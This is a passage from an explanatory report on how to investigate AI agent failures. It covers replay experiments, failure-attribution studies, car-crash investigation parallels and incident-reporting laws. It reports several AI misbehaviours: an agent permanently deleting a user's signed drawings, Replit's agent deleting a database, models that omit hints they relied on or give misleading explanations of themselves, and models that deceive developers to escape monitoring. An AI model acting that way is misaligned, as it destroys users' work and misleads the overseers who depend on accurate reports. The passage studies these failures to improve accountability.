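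In 82 of the 100 runs as found, the agent kept the signed drawings after the same request. A few successful reruns are therefore poor evidence that the product works. If the true failure rate is 18%, a company that repeats the task five times has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

The architect's wording made little difference in these runs, but it may still have some effect, because the interval includes reductions of up to 12 percentage points. The investigator would need about 5,500 runs of each request to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 18% and 16%. But these results are enough to reject the claim that a clearer request would have solved the whole problem, because the failure rate with the clearer request was probably at least 10%.

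The missing confirmation step is a much stronger candidate. Adding it eliminated about eight in nine of the failures, so the software company could have made this incident much less likely. If the only difference in the last row is the model version, the model's developer contributed too. But swapping versions doesn't show what in the training changed the behaviour, and the software company may have adopted the update without testing it.

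The investigator does not need a replay to judge the effect of the practice's decision about permissions. Without permission to delete signed drawings, the agent could not have deleted them, whatever the architect wrote.

The clearer request prevented 11% of the original failures, the confirmation step prevented 89%, and using the previous model prevented 72%. Restricted permissions would have prevented all of them. As in the example of the 1,000 crashes, these effects overlap, so the percentages are not shares of one total.

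An investigator can also distinguish the model from the product around it by rerunning the prompts on the underlying model without the scaffolding. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that claims staff may need to do this if an insurer excludes losses that originate in the model. If the bare model also proposes to delete everything over a year old, the software company's code is less likely to be the source of the idea. But the test removes the system prompt, tools and filters together, so if the behaviour disappears, the investigator still has to restore them separately to see which one mattered.

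### Where a replay can mislead

Suppose the investigator also makes the file list show revision numbers. This change alone reduces the failures from 18 to 17 in 100, but combined with the clearer request, it reduces them to 3. The clearer request was to look for replaced drawings, which the agent could not reliably identify without revision numbers. The revision numbers alone helped little while the request still used the word "old". An investigator who tested only one change at a time would have dismissed both, as with the alert and the dead battery in the pallet truck case.

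The Shapley value can divide the 15 prevented failures between the two changes, giving 8 to the clearer request and 7 to the revision numbers. Shah used the same calculation in a tool for replaying agents, to divide responsibility between steps. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, the calculation assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but Shah validated it only on artificial cases with known answers.

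A restored copy of an agent's environment can also differ from the original without the investigator noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an agent's test environment at 24 points and restored each save several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools randomly failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20%.

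The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that as well, all 24 matched the original. A fixed program chose the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real model. But the final scores were the same in every case, so anyone who compared only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure how well a replay matches the original and report the result before they draw conclusions about cause.

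Some runs cannot be restored. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, could reconstruct about 74% of the coding runs they selected, even though these ran in sealed software environments without a network connection. A company's live systems are likely to be harder to reconstruct. A web page that influenced the agent may have changed or disappeared, as Trout and colleagues note. Investigators also should not let an agent send real payments or emails again, so they have to replace the tools that do this with imitations, and the agent might act differently if it detects them.

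A replay also keeps the user's behaviour fixed. If the architect knew the agent would ask before deleting anything, she might write vaguer requests. She might also approve a list without reading it, unlike the program that stood in for her. The lockouts in the Key Largo case raised the same difficulty.

### Can software find the failed step?

Replays take time and computing power, so researchers have tried giving the log to a language model and asking it to identify the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from multi-agent systems. They defined a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and looked for the earliest in each run. This applies the counterfactual test to a single step, but both the models and the human experts had to judge from the logs whether a correction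 would have changed the outcome.

The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but no method found the right step in more than 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The experts also found the task hard. Each spent 23 to 31 hours on it and was unsure about 15% to 30% of the answers.

The methods were more useful across many failures. In the study's only hand-built system, they all correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use this to choose which component to improve, but it wouldn't settle the cause of a single incident.

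The step that caused a failure is even harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of them, and the paper's own method found it in 24.1%. The paper's method also checks whether an agent introduced an error or inherited it from an earlier instruction. An investigator needs that distinction because an agent that faithfully carries out a bad instruction did not originate the error. Two people who labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, so the human answers were uncertain too.

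A method could score much higher without finding the cause. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined runs in which researchers had inserted errors. In one set, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the error. Models trained on these examples found the error at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which would not help in a real incident.

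Shen and colleagues compared such judgements with replays. They restarted a coding agent repeatedly from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. If *V*ₜ is the agent's chance of success after step *t*, and *V*₀ its chance at the start, then that step's share of the failure is:

$$\text{share}_t = \frac{V_{t-1} - V_t}{V_0}$$

On a failed run, the chance of success ends at zero, so the shares add up to 100%. A negative share means the agent partly recovered at that step. Unlike a jury's percentages, the shares are measured. But the request, the product and the model stay the same throughout a run, so the shares divide the failure only among its steps and cannot measure how much the user or the designer contributed.

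Four recent OpenAI models read the same failed runs and gave 188 answers about where the agent had gone wrong. Only 7 named the step where the agent's measured chance of success fell the most. At 66% of the steps they picked, it had not fallen at all. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did little better, since half of the annotator's steps that the researchers tested showed no drop.

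The largest drop in the agent's chance of success usually came early, often when the agent had only read something and settled on a wrong idea. In one run, the chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when the agent searched for the wrong part of a program. The models tended to detect such a mistake only after the agent had stated it in full or acted on it. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances declined over many steps, so no single step could properly be called the cause of the failure.

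The replay method needed an average of 331 restarts per run, and when the researchers simulated repeating the whole procedure, it picked out the same step only 28% of the time. It also works only on tasks that the agent sometimes completes. If an agent nearly always fails a task, its chances are poor before it takes the first step, so the investigator has to look for the cause in the request, the product or the model's abilities.

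A more basic limitation is that most of these automatic methods can only name an agent or a step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a review of more than 1,600 runs in which poor system design and coordination did as much damage as individual model errors. A method that can only name a step cannot identify a missing confirmation screen as a cause. Investigators can use these tools to decide where to begin a replay, but should not treat the output as a finding about who was responsible.

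### How far to trust a model's explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An investigator can also ask a model to explain its actions afterwards. Both kinds of explanation can suggest causes, but neither is reliable enough to establish one.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to work out which answers a teenager had written, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. A model's confession, like the one from Replit's agent, is therefore not more likely to be accurate because it is convincing.

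A chain of thought is better evidence than a confession, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that it can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. It is a faithful explanation only if the stated steps affected the result and no important cause is left out.

Models often leave out causes when they write about their own behavior. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. Models that used a hint disclosed it in well under 20% of cases. If the architecture practice's agent wrote that it was skipping a check to save time, the investigator would have a useful lead, but a line in its system prompt could still have been the cause even if the agent never mentioned it.

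It is also hard to tell from the text which parts of the reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models from each step of their reasoning on mathematics problems. In one solution, two sentences looked almost equally important because both were about whether the model had made an error. One had no effect, but the other raised the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

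Models may explain their own decisions more accurately as they improve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could identify changes to a text that would alter their decisions. Larger models were right more often. But one way of prompting made the explanations less accurate, although they looked more like human reasoning. An investigator should therefore not judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds.

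An investigator can best use a model's explanation to decide what to test. If the agent wrote that it was deleting the signed drawings because they were more than a year old, the investigator can give the drawings newer dates and run the task again. If the deletions stop, the dates mattered, but if they continue at the same rate, something else caused them.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity do not yet replace this test. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three such tools and asked it to predict whether changing the prompt would change another model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with the tools than from the transcript alone.

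### Testing a confirmation or disclaimer

The confirmation step worked well in the replay only because the program standing in for the architect checked every list. When a person has to check, the step can fail for the same reasons as a weak alert in a car, and an investigator can test it in similar ways.

The investigator should establish whether a warning appeared when the user could still prevent the harm. A notice under a chat window that AI can make mistakes is always there, so the user can't tell from it which requests are riskier. A warning in the terms the user accepted months earlier helps even less. For the architecture practice, the right moment was after the agent had chosen the files and before it deleted them. A warning then could still have worked, even though the agent had already made its mistake. In the runs that Shen and colleagues studied, agents usually went wrong before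 or when they first changed a file, so there may often be time for such a check.

The user also has to understand what she is approving. In the two remaining failures, the agent's list showed only folder names, and the program could not detect that the folders contained signed drawings. An architect might have missed that too. The investigator can show the same screen to people with similar jobs and ask what they think will happen if they press "approve". Trout and colleagues recommend asking more broadly how the interface shaped the user's understanding of what the agent could and could not do.

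A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people routinely click through. If the practice's staff approved 990 of the last 1,000 requests, they may have stopped reading, or nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Very fast approvals, especially of long lists, would suggest that staff had stopped reading. A better test is to put some lists that staff should refuse into a safe copy of the system and count how many they approve.

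The result can be combined with the replay. If *c* is the proportion of people who approve without reading, and the rest are as careful as the program, the expected number of failures in 100 runs is:

$$18c + 2(1-c)$$

If three quarters of the staff click through the confirmation step without reading it, the step reduces the failures only from 18 to 14. A software company that had tested the step with attentive volunteers would have predicted a drop to 2.

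The investigator can use the same figures for the substitution test, which asks whether the architect's colleagues would also have approved the list. If most of them would have, the investigator should look at how often the agent asked for approval and how it presented the list. The company's records might show that it could have expected users to approve it.

The investigator should also ask why the deletion was permanent. If the agent had moved the drawings to a folder that kept them for 30 days, the practice could have recovered them even if the architect had approved the list without reading it.

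## What records and legal powers do investigators of AI incidents need?

An investigator needs the log, the model version and a copy of the tools to replay an AI agent's mistake, and the company whose product failed usually holds most of them. Car crash investigators have faced a similar problem for years. Missing records have left gaps in their findings, and can also bias a finding towards blaming the driver or the manufacturer for reasons unrelated to the crash.

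### What the Ford cars did not record

Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when the NTSB asked about it.

The cars had stored useful data, but the investigators needed Ford's help to read it, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The Board wrote that without this help it could not even have determined whether BlueCruise was on. The obvious account of each crash would then have been that a driver failed to notice a stopped car. The Board can subpoena a computer module, but the module is of little use if investigators can't decode its data.

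Some data did not exist. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and nobody found out why the module failed. In Philadelphia, the module kept only the last two seconds before impact, too little to show how the car ahead had moved. That is partly why nobody knows how long the driver could see the stopped Hyundai.

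Federal rules specify what a car's event data recorder, its equivalent of a black box, must store, but they don't require any data about partial automation. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but still did not require such data.

The NTSB had asked for more in 2017, after the Williston crash, in three recommendations:

- **H-17-37** asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand what an automated system and its driver had done.
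- **H-17-39** asked NHTSA to use those definitions as a benchmark for new cars, and wanted the data to be readily available to investigators.
- **H-17-40** asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes, and the miles driven with automation on, in a standard format.

NHTSA partly met the third recommendation in 2021, when it ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes. It later planned to consider new recording rules, but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed all three recommendations, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and replaced them with H-26-3. In letters sent that April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to record whether the system was available, whether it engaged or rejected a request to engage, which alerts the driver received and what faults occurred.

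The new recommendation is narrower than the old ones because it omits miles driven and the demand for ready access. The second omission may matter less, since manufacturers must already make a tool for reading the event data recorder commercially available, and H-26-3 would put the automation data under the same regulation. Better recording is clearly feasible, as the European Union has required all new passenger cars since July 2024 to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

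Uneven records also distort comparisons between companies. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically send the company reports of many of their crashes, whereas Ford's data programs did not transmit whether the airbags had been activated. Some of the gap may come from differences in the systems or how much people use them, but a regulator who relied on the raw counts would penalise Tesla for detecting its crashes. An AI developer with good monitoring could be penalised in the same way.

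### The missing data in Benavides

After a serious crash, a Tesla normally compiles a "snapshot" of data and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video showing what the car detected and its planned path. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* began asking for crash data and this video in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had never received the complete snapshot.

In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot that autumn. They found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the 2019 crash and that Tesla had kept it on its servers since then.

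Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash and left with files that a technician told him were corrupted. An anonymous hacker later found the key files within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. The car had marked its own copy of the files for deletion, as Teslas routinely do after an upload. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the uploaded copy too.

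The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Bloom refused. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), she found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately, but called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Tesla's lawyer told the two reporters that the company had been "clumsy".

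Both sides then used the recovered data at trial. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs pointed out that the car had detected people and given no warning. Tesla replied that the video showed how long George McGee would have had to react if he had been watching the road. The jury still had to decide who was responsible, but it had measurements to work from rather than guesses.

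The dispute over the data may also have affected the damages. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had told the jury about a cover-up that never happened, and that the data had no bearing on whether the car was defective. It quoted Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert, as telling the press that the jury "understood the punitive damages were due to Tesla's cover up". Bloom had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages. Cummings was not on the jury, so this is only her impression, but if she was right, part of the $200 million punished Tesla for how it handled records rather than for how it designed Autopilot.

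Investigators can't count on a hacker to recover missing data again. The hacker told the reporters that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data from a new crash. Most AI products run on a company's servers, so the police would not have a computer in storage for investigators to examine. If the developer loses its log of what an agent did, investigators probably can't recover it.

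### Investigating with the manufacturer's help

The NTSB handles this dependence through its party system. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it invites organisations with relevant expertise to take part as "parties". Ford was a party to both BlueCruise investigations. Parties help establish the facts. The NTSB then does its analysis without them, though they can submit their own to the public file.

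This arrangement lets the people who understand the product best explain it to the investigators, but those people work for a company with a great deal to lose. In the late 1990s the NTSB's chairman commissioned a study from RAND, a research organisation. The study, *Safety in the Skies*, concluded that the arrangement works well in most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that might compromise an investigation or appear to. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* later described concerns about companies lobbying over the wording of findings. Some experts wanted the Board to rely more on government laboratories and universities.

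Defenders of the system told Salon (1999) that every party has an interest, so the biases balance out. That is plausible for an airliner crash, where the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and the regulator can check each other's claims. In the BlueCruise cases, the only other parties were the San Antonio police and the Pennsylvania State Police, who could not challenge Ford about its software. An AI investigation could easily be as lopsided, with one developer and a customer who has never seen the AI system's instructions.

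The Board usually sanctions a party by removing it from the investigation. It removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation in 2018 for publishing its own account of the crash, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. Removal protects the investigation's independence but deprives investigators of some expertise, so they still need legal power to get the data.

In an NTSB investigation, the Board decides what to examine and the company helps. This gives the party system one clear advantage over the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI limited to one week of activity.

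### The records an AI investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues list the information that developers and deployers should keep. The table draws on their list and adds two items that mattered in the car cases, the warnings shown to users and earlier similar incidents.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked for, and what the model answered | Developer or deployer |
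| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, and what information it had | Deployer, and whoever runs the tool |
| Permissions, with their history | Who allowed the action, and when | Deployer or user |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update changed the behaviour | Developer |
| System instructions and scaffolding code | Whether the product's own instructions led to the error | Whoever built the agent |
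| Warnings and approval screens, with times | What the user knew while the harm was still preventable | Whoever built the agent |
| Earlier similar incidents | Whether the designer could have expected the failure | Developer and deployer |
| Internal test results | What the designer knew at release | Developer |

The records in the last two rows are the easiest to overlook because they are not in the incident log. Without them, an investigator can often show that a design contributed to the incident but not that the designer had reason to know it could. Investigators also need access to the model itself, since they can't replay an incident using a written description of an old version. Ezell and colleagues suggest providing this access on the developer's premises or through a special connection.

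Companies may delete these records before investigators ask for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. The NTSB received notice of the Philadelphia crash exactly 30 days after it happened, so a log kept for 30 days would have been about to be deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

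Keeping all records indefinitely would itself do harm, because prompts contain medical questions, business plans and other people's emails, and stored logs can leak. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case, and the company objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. A narrower duty would require a company to preserve the relevant records, including any it would normally delete, as soon as it learns of a possible serious incident. Investigators could then see the complete log, and the public report could contain a redacted version.

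Developers also have legitimate secrets, since a competitor could copy system instructions or training methods, and an attacker could use details of the safeguards. Investigators should still get these records, with restrictions on who else can see them. US law already lets the NTSB obtain trade secrets and limits when it can disclose them. It can publish them to protect health and safety, after giving the company a chance to comment. A harder problem is that outsiders can't check a finding that rests on secret evidence. A board could partly address this by publishing the results of its replays, such as how often the failure occurred with and without an approval step, while keeping the prompts confidential.

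### What current laws require

| Law or inquiry | Who reports | Who investigates | Must anyone examine the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider, overseen by national authorities | The provider must investigate the system, but the article does not list design causes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer; the EU's AI Office can also investigate | Yes, for developers that follow the code of practice |
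| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No investigation required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | No investigation required | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Companies behind authorised self-driving vehicles | Government inspectors | Not expressly, but inspectors must identify risks |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Companies that receive a subpoena | The commission | Only where the design bears on a possible breach of the law |

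The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. "Indirectly" matters because a person often acts between the system's error and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 includes the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system's wrong analysis of a medical image.

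Under Article 73, the provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider therefore makes the first judgement about cause. A company that regards a failure as user error may conclude it has nothing to report, although the word "indirectly" makes this hard to defend if the design encouraged the error. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would be valuable for AI agents, because developers can change them within hours.

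Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The article will have little practical effect until those dates.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but it comes closest to requiring an examination of design. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, calls for "the chain of events" and a root cause analysis that covers the factors behind the system's outputs. Ezell and colleagues note that the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis. The developer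 also writes the analysis, so the first account of the cause comes from an interested party.

The American state laws cover much rarer events. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include loss of control that causes injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers need only describe the incident briefly and explain why it qualifies.

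Replit's deleted database and Amazon's disruption clearly would not qualify as reportable incidents under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face might, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws require developers to report serious incidents to the state, but neither requires anyone to investigate the cause.

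Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises and demand information. They resemble a safety board, but they will investigate only incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, which excludes cars with Level 2 automation. The government plans to implement the Act fully in 2027. It will both appoint the inspectors and authorise the vehicles, so the inspectors' independence will depend partly on how it runs the scheme.

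In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These powers can give investigators evidence about internal tests and decisions that no customer could see.

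The FTC's test for unfair practices is also relevant to dividing cause. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. To apply this test to an AI product, the FTC would have to consider what users could have done to avoid the injury and what the design made difficult. But the FTC has no duty to publish an explanation of any incident, and it could settle a case without explaining the causes.

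### A new board or existing regulators?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modeled partly on the NTSB. Such a board could choose which serious failures to investigate, compel companies to hand over records, and publish its findings, all without having to prove a breach of the law. It could also notice when the same model had failed in both a hospital and a bank, which separate regulators might miss.

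Others would build on existing bodies. The British government took this approach in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, arguing that sector regulators understand the settings in which people use AI. A medical regulator investigating an AI system that misread a scan, for example, would already know how doctors use scans, which a new board would have to learn. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed common reporting standards across agencies, with both mandatory and voluntary reports.

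The cost of a board depends on how many cases it takes. The NTSB spends around $140 million a year, but an AI board could be much smaller if it investigated ten failures a year and left the rest to regulators. Expertise is a bigger problem, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. RAND found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened even the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. Ezell and colleagues expect regulators to be short of AI expertise too, so leaving all investigations to regulators would not avoid the problem. A single board would at least need only one team of specialists, which it could lend to regulators.

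The United States tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2021, on which officials and industry experts studied major breaches. In 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into government email accounts, and criticised the company's security culture. So a board can examine a powerful company's design decisions and publicly criticise them. But this one had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. It could not establish how the attackers had obtained a digital key used in the intrusion, and Microsoft had said that it no longer had the relevant logs because of its retention policies. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another breach.

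A board that investigates AI incidents would need a basis in law, fixed terms for its members and the power to compel evidence. The case for one is strongest for general-purpose agents like Replit's, because no sector regulator has a clear duty to investigate their failures. For cars, aircraft and medical devices, it makes more sense to give the existing investigators AI specialists and better access to records. Legislators could first require companies to preserve those records and decide later who should investigate, because a new board could not recover logs that companies had already deleted.
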